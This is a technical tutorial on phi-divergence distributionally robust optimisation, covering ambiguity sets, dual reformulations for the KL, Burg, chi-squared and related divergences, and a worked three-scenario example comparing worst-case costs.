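# Phi-divergence distributionally robust optimisation and the choice of the ambiguity radius from data

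## Deciding from a sample, and the sets of distributions built from phi-divergences

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making decisions when the exact probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. It considers every plausible distribution, rather than a single estimate, and chooses the decision whose highest expected cost across those distributions is lowest. In the phi-divergence version, a distribution is plausible if its divergence from the observed frequencies is no more than a chosen number, called the radius. Phi-divergences measure how much two distributions differ, and include the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the chi-squared distance.

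An uncertain quantity has m possible outcomes, or scenarios, and decision x has cost cᵢ(x) in scenario i. Under a distribution p, the expected cost is Σ pᵢcᵢ(x), and a decision-maker who knew the true distribution would minimise this over the feasible decisions. Usually the decision-maker has only a sample of N independent observations. If scenario i occurs Nᵢ times, its frequency is qᵢ = Nᵢ/N, and the vector q is the empirical distribution. The sample average approximation replaces the unknown distribution with q and minimises Σ qᵢcᵢ(x), with no allowance for sampling error.

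In a small example, three scenarios occur 60, 30 and 10 times in 100 observations, so q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Decision A costs 0, 10 and 50 in the three scenarios, and decision B costs 11 in every scenario. On the sample, A has a mean cost of 8 with a standard deviation of 14.70. The sample average approximation picks A because its mean cost is lower than B's.

That choice is less secure than the gap between 8 and 11 makes it appear. The standard error of A's mean is 14.70/√100 = 1.47, so B's cost is only about two standard errors away. Most of the doubt is about the probability of the expensive third scenario. If that probability were really 0.16 and the first scenario's were 0.54, A would cost 11 on average, the same as B, yet the third scenario would still occur ten times or fewer in about 6 per cent of samples of 100.

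### The optimizer's curse

Sampling error averages out for any decision fixed in advance, because the sample mean of its cost is an unbiased estimate. But the decision maker chooses the decision with the lowest estimated cost, which tends to be one whose cost the sample underestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof for values to be maximised. Restated for costs, it has two steps. First, the lowest estimate is never above the estimate for the truly best decision, which is right on average, so the predicted cost is on average no higher than the true optimum. Second, the true cost of the chosen decision cannot be below the true optimum. The predicted cost is therefore, on average, at or below the true cost of the chosen decision.

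Smith and Winkler considered three alternatives with identical true values and independent, normally distributed, unbiased estimates. The estimate of the chosen alternative is then too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations on average, rising to 1.03 with four alternatives and 1.54 with ten. The bias is largest when the true values are equal, because estimation error is less likely to determine the choice when one alternative is clearly better. Positive correlation between the estimates reduces the bias, which matters here because every decision is evaluated on the same sample. In their example with two alternatives, each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The chosen alternative is overestimated 75 per cent of the time if the estimates are independent, but the average error is zero if they are perfectly positively correlated.

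The same thing happens in the running example, where only one estimate is uncertain. Suppose the true distribution is (0.54, 0.30, 0.16), so that the expected cost is 11 whether the decision maker chooses A or B. The predicted cost, which is the smaller of 11 and A's sample mean, averages roughly 10.3 over repeated samples.

*Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) notes that the bias falls monotonically with the sample size, but reports numerical experiments in which it was still significant in large samples. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) relates the bias to overfitting in machine learning, where a model's loss is lower on its training data than on new data.

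One remedy is to add a safety margin to the predicted cost. Liu and colleagues object that the standard bounds for choosing the margin can be loose, and that they depend on how rich the class of cost functions is, which may be hard to determine. Adding the same margin to every decision also doesn't change the choice, because A still has a lower predicted cost than B. To change the decision, the correction has to be larger for A, whose cost depends heavily on a rare scenario, than for B, whose cost doesn't depend on that scenario.

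### The ambiguity set

A worst case over distributions has this property. Let P(ρ) be the ambiguity set, the set of distributions whose divergence from q is at most the radius ρ. The decision maker solves

min over x of max over p in P(ρ) of Σ pᵢcᵢ(x).

The inner maximum is the worst-case expected cost of x. For B it is 11 at every radius. For A it is 8 at ρ = 0, where the set contains only q, and it would reach 50 if the set contained every distribution on the three scenarios. As ρ grows, the choice changes from A to B at a radius that depends on the divergence. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that a set containing only the true distribution gives ordinary stochastic optimisation, while a set containing all distributions gives classical robust optimisation, which guards against the worst single outcome.

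Worst-case decisions over a set of distributions predate phi-divergence sets: in 1958, Herbert Scarf used this approach to choose an order quantity for a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand. In *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems*, Wang, Glynn and Ye (2013) criticise sets based only on such moments for two reasons. First, these sets discard most of the data. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 50 and a normal distribution with mean and standard deviation 50 lead to the same set, and so the same decision, despite their different shapes. Second, the worst-case distribution can be implausible, as in Scarf's problem, where it puts all demand on two points. A set centred on q uses all the observed frequencies, and the decision maker can shrink it towards q as data accumulates.

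### Phi-divergences

A phi-divergence compares two distributions scenario by scenario, through the ratios pᵢ/qᵢ:

I(p, q) = Σ qᵢ φ(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where φ is a convex function on t ≥ 0 with φ(1) = 0. It is the q-weighted average of φ applied to the ratios. If p = q, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Otherwise the convexity of φ guarantees that it is not negative, because the average of φ over the ratios is at least φ of their average, which is φ(1).

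When qᵢ = 0 the ratio is undefined, so two conventions define the term. The first sets 0·φ(0/0) = 0, so a scenario with no probability under either distribution adds nothing to the divergence. The second sets 0·φ(a/0) = a·lim φ(t)/t as t grows, for a > 0. This is the amount added to the divergence when a distribution gives probability a to a scenario that never occurred in the sample. The limit is infinite for some divergences, which rules out any such distribution, and finite for others.

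Adding a multiple of t − 1 to φ leaves the divergence unchanged when p and q both sum to one, so t log t and t log t − t + 1 define the same set. The table below uses the version that is never negative, as papers usually do. It draws on the lists in Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, and in Love and Bayraksan's *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*. The φ* column gives the convex conjugate, where φ*(s) is the largest value of st − φ(t) over t ≥ 0. The conjugate appears in the dual problem, which yields the worst-case cost by minimising over a few multipliers. φ* is infinite outside the stated range of s. The last column evaluates each divergence at p = (0.54, 0.30, 0.16), the distribution under which A costs 11.

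| Divergence | I(p, q) | φ(t) | φ*(s) | φ''(1) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) | t log t − t + 1 | eˢ − 1 | 1 | 0.0183 |
| Burg | Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) | −log t + t − 1 | −log(1 − s), s < 1 | 1 | 0.0162 |
| Chi-squared | Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/pᵢ | (t − 1)²/t | 2 − 2√(1 − s), s ≤ 1 | 2 | 0.0292 |
| Modified chi-squared | Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ | (t − 1)² | −1 for s < −2; s + s²/4 for s ≥ −2 | 2 | 0.0420 |
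| Hellinger | Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² | (√t − 1)² | s/(1 − s), s < 1 | 1/2 | 0.0086 |
| Variation | Σ ∣pᵢ − qᵢ∣ | ∣t − 1∣ | −1 for s < −1; s for −1 ≤ s ≤ 1 | none (kink at 1) | 0.1200 |

The same distribution lies at a distance of 0.0086 by one measure and 0.12 by another, so a radius means nothing until one knows which divergence it belongs to. Most of the spread among the smooth divergences comes from φ''(1), the curvature of φ at 1. Near t = 1 the normalised φ(t) is approximately φ''(1)(t − 1)²/2, and therefore, for p close to q,

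I(p, q) ≈ (φ''(1)/2) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ.

In the example, the sum is 0.042. The approximation gives 0.021 for both the Kullback–Leibler and Burg divergences, somewhat above the exact values, because the third scenario's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.16, which is not a small change. The formula does not apply to the variation distance, because its function phi has a corner at 1 and so has no second derivative there.

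Constant factors differ between papers too. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define the variation distance with a factor of one half, so a radius of 0.12 in the table's units is 0.06 in theirs. A radius copied from one paper into another paper's formula can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The survey also calls the modified chi-squared divergence "Pearson" and the chi-squared divergence "Neyman".

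### Exchanging the arguments

Most phi-divergences are not distances in the geometric sense. Many fail the triangle inequality, and in general I(p, q) differs from I(q, p). Exchanging the arguments does not lead out of the family, however. For each φ there is an adjoint function

φ̃(t) = t φ(1/t),

which is again convex with φ̃(1) = 0. Substituting it into the definition gives Σ qᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ)φ(qᵢ/pᵢ) = Σ pᵢφ(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is the original divergence with p and q exchanged. The Kullback–Leibler and Burg functions are adjoints of each other, and so are the two chi-squared functions. The Hellinger and variation functions are their own adjoints, which is another way of saying that those two divergences are symmetric. A theory that always keeps q in the second place therefore covers both orders.

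With D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), there are two different sets to keep apart:

- the **KL ball** contains all p with D(p‖q) ≤ ρ, and every distribution in it puts its whole probability on scenarios that occurred in the sample;
- the **Burg ball** contains all p with D(q‖p) ≤ ρ, and it can give weight to scenarios that did not occur.

Papers use the names of these divergences inconsistently. Kuhn and colleagues call the Burg divergence "likelihood" or "reverse Kullback–Leibler". Love and Bayraksan state that three earlier papers, by Calafiore, by Hu and Hong, and by Wang and colleagues, use "Kullback–Leibler" for the Burg order. They seem to be mistaken about Hu and Hong (2013), since *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* puts the candidate distribution first and the nominal one (the centre of the set) second, which gives the KL ball. Kuhn and colleagues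 also classify Calafiore's set as Kullback–Leibler. Ben-Tal and colleagues obtain both divergences as limits of a one-parameter family due to Cressie and Read, but a footnote swaps the two limits, which a table on the next page assigns correctly. It is safer to ignore the name and check which distribution appears outside the logarithm.

The name "likelihood" fits because Wang and colleagues define their set as all p for which Σ Nᵢ log pᵢ ≥ γ, that is, all distributions under which the observed data reach a given log-likelihood. Dividing by N and rearranging turns this condition into D(q‖p) ≤ ρ, with γ = Σ Nᵢ log qᵢ − Nρ. The Burg ball therefore consists of the distributions that make the data at least e^(−Nρ) times as likely as q does. For p = (0.54, 0.30, 0.16), N·D(q‖p) = 100 × 0.0162 = 1.62, so the observed counts are about e^(−1.62), or one-fifth, as likely under p as under q.

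### How the method developed

Csiszár (1963) and Ali and Silvey (1966) introduced phi-divergences, which were first used to build ambiguity sets four decades later. Calafiore (2007), in *Ambiguous risk measures and optimal robust portfolios*, chose portfolios that were optimal in the worst case over all return distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler distance of a nominal one. Ben-Tal and colleagues describe his method as requiring a nested optimisation. Wang, Glynn and Ye built the likelihood set from observed counts, extending a 2009 tutorial paper by Wang. Ben-Tal and colleagues, in a 2011 working paper published in *Management Science* in 2013, treated the whole phi-divergence family, replaced the nested problem with a single tractable one, and tied the radius to statistical confidence sets. Hu and Hong used only the Kullback–Leibler divergence but allowed continuous distributions,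 whereas Calafiore and Ben-Tal and colleagues had assumed a finite set of outcomes. Ben-Tal and colleagues had left open how the various divergences behave and which to choose. Love and Bayraksan then studied this question for problems in which some decisions can wait until the scenario is known. Rahimian and Mehrotra refer readers to Bayraksan and Love's 2015 tutorial, *Data-Driven Stochastic Programming Using Phi-Divergences*, for an introduction.

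## Reducing the worst case to a problem in one or two variables

For a fixed decision, the worst-case expected cost is the maximum over m probabilities that must sum to one and stay within the radius. With thousands of scenarios, this maximum cannot be found by hand, and it must be recomputed for every decision under consideration. Convex duality replaces it with a minimum over two multipliers, one for each constraint. For the most widely used divergences, one of the multipliers can then be eliminated using calculus.

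### Deriving the dual

Since the decision stays fixed, write cᵢ for cᵢ(x). Ben-Tal and colleagues attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the limit on the divergence and a multiplier μ, which may have either sign, to the total probability. This gives the Lagrangian

L(p, λ, μ) = Σ pᵢcᵢ + λ(ρ − Σ qᵢφ(pᵢ/qᵢ)) + μ(1 − Σ pᵢ).

If p lies in the ambiguity set, the second term is non-negative and the third is zero, so L is at least the expected cost under p. Maximising L over all non-negative vectors p, including those that break the two constraints, cannot lower its maximum. The maximum of L over p ≥ 0 is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case cost for any λ ≥ 0 and any μ.

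This bound is easy to compute because it separates over the scenarios. Collecting the terms in each pᵢ gives

L = μ + ρλ + Σ [pᵢ(cᵢ − μ) − λqᵢφ(pᵢ/qᵢ)],

and each bracket contains only one probability. Substituting t = pᵢ/qᵢ turns the bracket into qᵢ[t(cᵢ − μ) − λφ(t)]. By the definition of the convex conjugate, its largest value over t ≥ 0 is qᵢλφ*((cᵢ − μ)/λ). The smallest of all these upper bounds is the dual problem:

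min over λ ≥ 0 and μ of μ + ρλ + λ Σ qᵢ φ*((cᵢ − μ)/λ).

Because the problem is convex, the smallest upper bound equals the worst case if some point satisfies the inequality constraint strictly (Slater's condition). The empirical distribution does so whenever ρ > 0, because its divergence from itself is zero. Slater's condition also guarantees that some λ and μ attain the minimum. When ρ = 0, the condition fails, and the dual value still approaches the sample mean, but typically only as λ grows without limit.

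The function being minimised is jointly convex in λ and μ. Adding κ(t − 1) to φ only shifts the optimal μ by κλ. The optimal λ is the rate at which the worst-case cost rises with the radius.

Anything else the decision maker knows about p can be included in the same way if it can be written as linear inequalities on q. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that each inequality adds one multiplier to the dual. In the running example, suppose the third scenario's probability is known to be at most 0.15. At the radius used below, this bound lowers the worst-case cost of decision A over the KL ball from 11.90 to 11.17.

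### Recovering the worst-case distribution

The dual also yields the distribution that produces the worst case. The value of t that attains the maximum in φ*(s) is the derivative of φ* at s. At the optimal multipliers, therefore,

pᵢ = qᵢ (φ*)′((cᵢ − μ)/λ).

Setting the derivative of the dual objective with respect to μ to zero recovers the original constraint that these probabilities sum to one. Doing the same with λ recovers the divergence constraint with equality, so their divergence from q is ρ.

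Since φ* is convex, its derivative never falls as s rises. For any phi-divergence, the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ is therefore at least as high for a scenario with a larger loss as for one with a smaller loss. How quickly the ratio rises with the loss depends on φ*.

Ben-Tal and colleagues use this formula in an investment problem. They find that a robust investor has the same optimality conditions as an ordinary investor who maximises expected utility, but with the recovered probabilities in place of the estimated ones. They exclude the modified chi-squared and variation distances from this result because the derivative of φ* can be zero for both, which would give a scenario zero weight. The asset-pricing equation they want to match requires every weight to be positive.

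### The KL ball

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, φ*(s) = eˢ − 1. The dual objective is

μ + ρλ + λ Σ qᵢ exp((cᵢ − μ)/λ) − λ.

Because the exponential turns a shift by μ into a factor, the optimal μ has a closed form. The derivative with respect to μ is zero when Σ qᵢ exp((cᵢ − μ)/λ) = 1, which gives μ = λ log Σ qᵢ exp(cᵢ/λ). The last two terms of the objective then cancel, leaving

min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log Σ qᵢ exp(cᵢ/λ).

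The worst-case distribution reweights the sample exponentially, with pᵢ proportional to qᵢ exp(cᵢ/λ). When the radius is small, λ is large and the factors exp(cᵢ/λ) are nearly equal. As the radius grows, λ falls and weight moves towards the scenarios with the largest losses cᵢ.

Decision A has costs 0, 10 and 50, with q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and ρ = 0.02996. At this radius, a large-sample approximation gives the set a 95 per cent chance of containing the true distribution. The objective is smallest near λ = 69.8, where the factors exp(cᵢ/λ) are 1, 1.154 and 2.047. Their q-weighted sum is 1.151, whose logarithm is 0.1405, so the objective is 69.8 × 0.02996 + 69.8 × 0.1405, or about 2.09 + 9.81 = 11.90.

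Dividing the three products qᵢ exp(cᵢ/λ) by 1.151 gives p = (0.521, 0.301, 0.178). The expected cost under p is also 11.90, so the dual and the original problem agree. A rough guess at λ would still have given a valid upper bound. For example, λ = 50 gives 12.18.

### The Burg ball

The Burg divergence has φ*(s) = −log(1 − s), which is finite only for s < 1. Every scenario must therefore satisfy cᵢ < μ + λ, at least if it occurred in the sample. This suggests replacing μ with α = μ + λ, since 1 − (cᵢ − μ)/λ then simplifies to (α − cᵢ)/λ. The dual objective becomes

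α − λ + ρλ + λ log λ − λ Σ qᵢ log(α − cᵢ).

For fixed α it is convex in λ, and its derivative is zero when log λ = Σ qᵢ log(α − cᵢ) − ρ. In other words, λ is e^(−ρ) times the geometric mean of the gaps α − cᵢ, weighted by q. Everything after the first two terms then cancels, and the objective is just α − λ:

min over α ≥ cₘₐₓ of α − e^(−ρ) Π (α − cᵢ)^qᵢ,

where cₘₐₓ is the largest cost over all scenarios, including any that never occurred. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2021), in *From Data to Decisions*, state exactly this formula for a finite set of scenarios, writing r for the radius.

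They also limit the search for α to a bounded interval:

cₘₐₓ ≤ α ≤ (cₘₐₓ − e^(−ρ)c̄)/(1 − e^(−ρ)),

where c̄ is the mean cost in the sample. The upper limit follows from the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, here α − c̄. The objective is therefore at least (1 − e^(−ρ))α + e^(−ρ)c̄. At α = cₘₐₓ the objective is no more than cₘₐₓ, so a minimiser cannot make this lower bound exceed cₘₐₓ. For decision A the interval runs from 50 to about 1,431, wide but finite.

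The minimum for A at ρ = 0.02996 lies near α = 93.6, where the gaps are 93.6, 83.6 and 43.6 and their weighted geometric mean is 83.83. Multiplying this mean by e^(−0.02996) = 0.9705 gives λ = 81.35, and the worst-case cost is 93.6 − 81.35 = 12.25.

The derivative of φ* is 1/(1 − s), so the worst-case probabilities are pᵢ = qᵢλ/(α − cᵢ), or (0.521, 0.292, 0.187). The factor multiplying qᵢ is inversely proportional to the distance between cᵢ and α. Compared with the worst case over the KL ball, the worst case over the Burg ball has a little probability moved from the middle scenario to the expensive one.

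### The modified chi-squared ball and the Cressie–Read family

For the modified chi-squared divergence, both branches of the conjugate fit into one expression, φ*(s) = (1 + s/2)₊² − 1, where (a)₊ means a if a is positive and zero otherwise. Substituting η = μ − 2λ turns the dual objective into

η + (1 + ρ)λ + (1/(4λ)) Σ qᵢ(cᵢ − η)₊².

Only the last two terms contain λ, one proportional to it and the other to its reciprocal. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which leaves

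min over η of η + √(1 + ρ) · (Σ qᵢ(cᵢ − η)₊²)^½.

The worst-case pᵢ is proportional to qᵢ(cᵢ − η)₊, so a scenario that costs less than η loses all its probability.

As long as every cost is at least η, the positive parts have no effect and the sum is σ² + (c̄ − η)², with σ the standard deviation of the cost in the sample. The minimising η is then c̄ − σ/√ρ, and the worst case takes a familiar form:

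c̄ + √ρ · σ, with pᵢ = qᵢ(1 + √ρ(cᵢ − c̄)/σ).

For decision A, the radius with the same nominal coverage of the true distribution is 0.0599, twice as large as before because φ″(1) is 2 instead of 1. The worst-case cost is 8 + 0.2447 × 14.70 = 11.60, with p = (0.520, 0.310, 0.170) and η = −52.1.

The mean-plus-standard-deviation formula holds until the probability of the lowest-cost scenario reaches zero, at ρ = (σ/(c̄ − cₘᵢₙ))², where cₘᵢₙ is the smallest cost in the sample. For A this is 216/64 = 3.375, far above the radius in use. Above this value of ρ, the formula overstates the worst case. At ρ = 5, for example, it gives 40.86, which requires a probability of −0.13 for the first scenario, while minimising over η gives the correct value, 40.49.

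| Set | Radius | Optimal variable | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Expected cost of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution only | 0 | none | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 8.00 |
| Modified chi-squared ball | 0.0599 | η = −52.1 | 0.520 | 0.310 | 0.170 | 11.60 |
| KL ball | 0.02996 | λ = 69.8 | 0.521 | 0.301 | 0.178 | 11.90 |
| Burg ball | 0.02996 | α = 93.6 | 0.521 | 0.292 | 0.187 | 12.25 |

All three worst cases are above 11, the certain cost of B, so a decision maker using any of these sets would choose B.

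These divergences all belong, up to a constant factor, to the family that Cressie and Read proposed:

φ_θ(t) = (1 − θ + θt − t^θ)/(θ(1 − θ)).

The limit θ → 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and θ → 0 gives the Burg divergence. Setting θ = 2 gives half the modified chi-squared divergence, θ = −1 gives half the chi-squared divergence, and θ = 1/2 gives twice the Hellinger divergence. Converting between the two scales also requires rescaling the radius.

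The conjugate is φ*(s) = [(1 − (1 − θ)s)^(θ/(θ−1)) − 1]/θ, where, for θ > 1, 1 − (1 − θ)s is replaced by zero if it is negative. Kuhn and colleagues omit the −1 in their table of conjugates, a misprint that would add λ/θ to the dual objective.

The steps used for the modified chi-squared ball work for the whole family. Let r = θ/(θ − 1). For θ > 1 the worst-case cost is

min over η of η + (1 + θ(θ − 1)ρ)^(1/θ) · (Σ qᵢ(cᵢ − η)₊^r)^(1/r).

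For θ < 1, other than θ = 0, it is

min over α ≥ cₘₐₓ of α − (1 − θ(1 − θ)ρ)^(1/θ) · (Σ qᵢ(α − cᵢ)^r)^(1/r).

When θ is between 0 and 1, this formula requires ρ to be less than 1/(θ(1 − θ)), the largest value the divergence can take. The last factor is a power mean of the gaps α − cᵢ. As θ approaches 0, so does r, and the power mean becomes the geometric mean in the Burg formula. The table below restates the results in the original scaling of the divergences, so that ρ means the same as in their definitions.

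| Divergence | Worst-case expected cost | Weight of an observed scenario, up to a common factor |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log Σ qᵢ exp(cᵢ/λ) | qᵢ exp(cᵢ/λ) |
| Burg | min over α ≥ cₘₐₓ of α − e^(−ρ) Π (α − cᵢ)^qᵢ | qᵢ/(α − cᵢ) |
| Chi-squared | min over α ≥ cₘₐₓ of α − (Σ qᵢ√(α − cᵢ))²/(1 + ρ) | qᵢ/√(α − cᵢ) |
| Hellinger (ρ < 2) | min over α ≥ cₘₐₓ of α − (1 − ρ/2)²/Σ(qᵢ/(α − cᵢ)) | qᵢ/(α − cᵢ)² |
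| Modified chi-squared | min over η of η + √(1 + ρ)(Σ qᵢ(cᵢ − η)₊²)^½ | qᵢ(cᵢ − η)₊ |

The family also explains why the three worked values differ although the radii match. In the Cressie–Read scaling φ″(1) = 1 for every θ, while the third derivative of φ_θ at 1 is θ − 2. Expanding the worst case for a small radius gives

c̄ + √(2ρ) · σ + (2 − θ)ρk/(3σ²) + smaller terms,

where k is the third central moment of the cost, a measure of its skewness. The first two terms are the same for all members of the family and come to 11.60 here. For A, k/σ² = 7104/216 = 32.9, so the third term adds nothing for the modified chi-squared divergence (θ = 2), 0.33 for Kullback–Leibler and 0.66 for Burg. The resulting approximations are 11.60, 11.93 and 12.25. If A's costs were symmetric around their mean, the three values would be much closer together.

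The second term is exact for the KL ball when the cost is linear in a normally distributed quantity. Kuhn and colleagues present Hu and Hong's result that the worst case over the ball is then the nominal mean plus √(2ρ) standard deviations, and the worst-case distribution is the same normal distribution with its mean shifted.

### Variation distance, and the cases that keep two variables

The variation distance does not need a numerical search at all. Its conjugate is max(s, −1) for s ≤ 1 and infinite beyond, so the dual requires cᵢ − μ ≤ λ for every scenario. (The linear programme in the appendix of Ben-Tal and colleagues has this inequality the wrong way round.) For fixed λ the objective never falls as μ rises, so the best μ is the smallest allowed, cₘₐₓ − λ. Substituting it, and writing τ = cₘₐₓ − 2λ, gives

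(ρ/2)cₘₐₓ + min over τ of {(1 − ρ/2)τ + Σ qᵢ(cᵢ − τ)₊}.

A minimising τ is the ρ/2-quantile of the cost, which can be found by sorting the costs. The minimum is (1 − ρ/2) times the average cost over the highest-cost 1 − ρ/2 of the probability. In finance, this average is called the conditional value-at-risk. Kuhn and colleagues derive the same closed form, with their radius equal to ρ/2.

The worst-case distribution moves probability ρ/2 from the scenarios with the lowest loss to the one with the highest loss. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) prove the formula in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* by treating the removal and the addition of probability as separate operations.

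For decision A and ρ = 0.12, the worst case moves 0.06 of probability from the first scenario to the third, giving (0.54, 0.30, 0.16). With this divergence, 0.12 is therefore exactly the radius at which A's worst-case cost equals the cost of B.

These reductions depend on the form of φ*. When φ* is exponential, μ factors out. When it is a logarithm or a power, a change of variable turns λ into a factor that can be eliminated by calculus. Neither simplification is available for the J-divergence, the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both orders, which has φ(t) = (t − 1) log t. Its conjugate has no closed form in elementary functions.

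Ben-Tal and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting φ into its Kullback–Leibler and Burg parts, φ₁ and φ₂. The conjugate of the sum at s is the smallest value of φ₁*(s₁) + φ₂*(s₂) over all s₁ and s₂ that sum to s. The dual then has one extra variable per scenario in addition to λ and μ, which makes it larger but still convex. The same method works when the ambiguity set is an intersection of several balls, with a separate λ for each ball.

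The divergence with φ(t) = |t − 1|^θ, for θ > 1, lies in between. While all the worst-case probabilities are positive, λ drops out and the worst case is

c̄ + ρ^(1/θ) · min over μ of (Σ qᵢ|cᵢ − μ|^r)^(1/r), with r = θ/(θ − 1) as before.

Once a probability reaches zero, the conjugate is flat at −1, and in general both variables remain in the problem. Ben-Tal and colleagues omit this flat branch from their table entry for the divergence, but include it for the modified chi-squared divergence, which is the case θ = 2. Without the branch, the formula allows negative probabilities and can overstate the worst case.

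### Where the reduction breaks

The dual divides by λ, so λ = 0 needs separate treatment. Ben-Tal and colleagues define 0·φ*(s/0) as zero for s ≤ 0 and as infinite for s > 0. At λ = 0, μ must then be at least as large as every cost, and the dual's value is the largest cost. This is the correct worst case when the ambiguity set contains a distribution that puts all its probability on the highest-cost scenarios. The derivative formula for pᵢ does not apply at λ = 0.

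For the KL ball, the worst case reaches the largest observed cost at a finite radius. If the scenarios with that cost have a combined frequency Q, putting all the probability on them requires a divergence of log(1/Q). Near λ = 0, the one-variable objective is roughly the largest observed cost plus λ(ρ − log(1/Q)). If ρ < log(1/Q), the objective decreases at first, so its minimum is at some positive λ. If ρ ≥ log(1/Q), it increases from λ = 0, so the worst case stays at the largest observed cost.

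For decision A the threshold is log 10 = 2.30, about 77 times the radius used above. The modified chi-squared ball reaches the same ceiling at a radius of 1/Q − 1 = 9. The Burg ball never quite reaches it, because any distribution that gives zero probability to an observed scenario is infinitely far from q.

Decision B is in this position at every positive radius. Its cost is always 11, so Q = 1 and log(1/Q) = 0. The KL objective is therefore 11 + λρ, which is smallest at λ = 0. A program that divides by λ can fail on B, the safest decision available.

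Saturation also means that the KL ball gives no protection against a cost higher than any in the sample. Van Parys and colleagues object that it excludes distributions that could well have generated the data. The Burg ball includes such distributions, but the derivation needs an extra step to account for them.

For an unobserved scenario, the bracket in the Lagrangian is pᵢ(cᵢ − μ − λφ∞), where φ∞ is the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. The bracket is unbounded above unless μ + λφ∞ ≥ cᵢ. Kuhn and colleagues include this condition in their dual for general distributions. For the Burg, chi-squared, Hellinger and variation divergences, φ∞ = 1, so the constraint α ≥ cₘₐₓ also covers unobserved scenarios. For the Kullback–Leibler and modified chi-squared divergences, φ∞ is infinite, so the condition always holds when λ is positive.

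Suppose the running example has a fourth scenario that never occurred. If A's cost in that scenario is at most 93.6, the optimal α already satisfies the constraint and the Burg worst case remains 12.25. If the cost is 200, α has to rise to 200, the Burg worst case becomes 14.29, and the unobserved scenario has a probability of 0.026 in that worst case. The KL worst case is still 11.90.

Some authors restrict the Burg ball to observed scenarios. Van Parys and colleagues point out that the formula then stays the same, except that α need only be at least the largest observed cost.

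If costs have no upper limit, the constraint on α cannot hold and the Burg worst case is infinite at every positive radius. This is because the ball allows a probability of up to 1 − e^(−ρ), about 0.03 in the example, on outcomes outside the sample, and the cost of those outcomes has no limit. Van Parys and colleagues avoid the problem in their extension to continuous outcomes by assuming a closed and bounded set of outcomes and a continuous cost. Chen and colleagues describe the same difficulty for any ambiguity set that lets a small fraction of the probability move anywhere, which includes the variation ball.

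The KL ball excludes outcomes that are impossible under the nominal distribution, but its worst-case mean can still be infinite. When the nominal distribution is continuous, the sum in the dual becomes an expectation, and the dual objective is λρ + λ log E[exp(c/λ)]. If the nominal cost is exponentially distributed with mean 50, the expectation is finite only for λ > 50, but the minimum still exists and gives a worst-case mean of 63.3 at ρ = 0.02996. If the nominal cost is lognormal or has a power-law tail, the expectation is infinite for every λ, so the worst-case mean is infinite too.

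Suppose, for example, that the nominal cost has a power tail, with probability 1/C² of exceeding any large C. Raising that probability to about 1/√C adds at least roughly √C to the expected cost. The divergence is about 1.5 log C/√C, which tends to zero as C grows, so a ball of any positive radius contains distributions with arbitrarily high expected costs. A weaker condition on the tail is enough for the modified chi-squared ball, whose worst case is finite whenever the nominal cost has finite variance.

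A decision maker who centres the KL ball on the empirical distribution will not see this failure, because a finite sample always has finite exponential moments. The formula therefore returns a finite number however heavy the true tail is, but that number can depend strongly on the few largest costs in the sample.

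## How the choice of divergence shapes the worst-case distribution

At a small radius, all the smooth divergences give nearly the same worst case, because only the curvature of φ at 1 matters. They differ more when the worst case pushes a ratio pᵢ/qᵢ far from 1. The extremes are a ratio of zero, where a scenario in the sample loses all its probability, and an infinite ratio, where a scenario missing from the sample gains some. Love and Bayraksan classify phi-divergences by what they permit at these two extremes.

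### Suppressing and popping

A divergence can *suppress* a scenario if its ambiguity set can contain a distribution with pᵢ = 0 although qᵢ > 0. Such a scenario adds qᵢφ(0) to the divergence, so a large enough radius allows suppression exactly when φ(0) is finite. A divergence can *pop* a scenario if the set can contain a distribution with pᵢ > 0 although qᵢ = 0. Such a scenario adds pᵢφ∞, where φ∞ is the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows, so popping is possible only if φ∞ is finite, and then at every positive radius.

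| | Can suppress (φ(0) finite) | Cannot suppress (φ(0) infinite) |
|---|---|---|
| **Can pop (φ∞ finite)** | Hellinger, variation | Burg, chi-squared |
| **Cannot pop (φ∞ infinite)** | Kullback–Leibler, modified chi-squared | J-divergence |

The limits are quick to check:

- For Hellinger and variation, φ(0) = 1, and φ(t)/t is (1 − 1/√t)² and |1 − 1/t| respectively, both of which tend to 1.
- For Burg and chi-squared, φ contains −log t and 1/t respectively, which have no bound near zero, while φ(t)/t tends to 1.
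- For Kullback–Leibler and modified chi-squared, φ(0) = 1, but φ(t)/t grows like log t and like t.
- For the J-divergence, φ(t) = (t − 1) log t is unbounded near zero, and φ(t)/t = (1 − 1/t) log t is unbounded as t grows.

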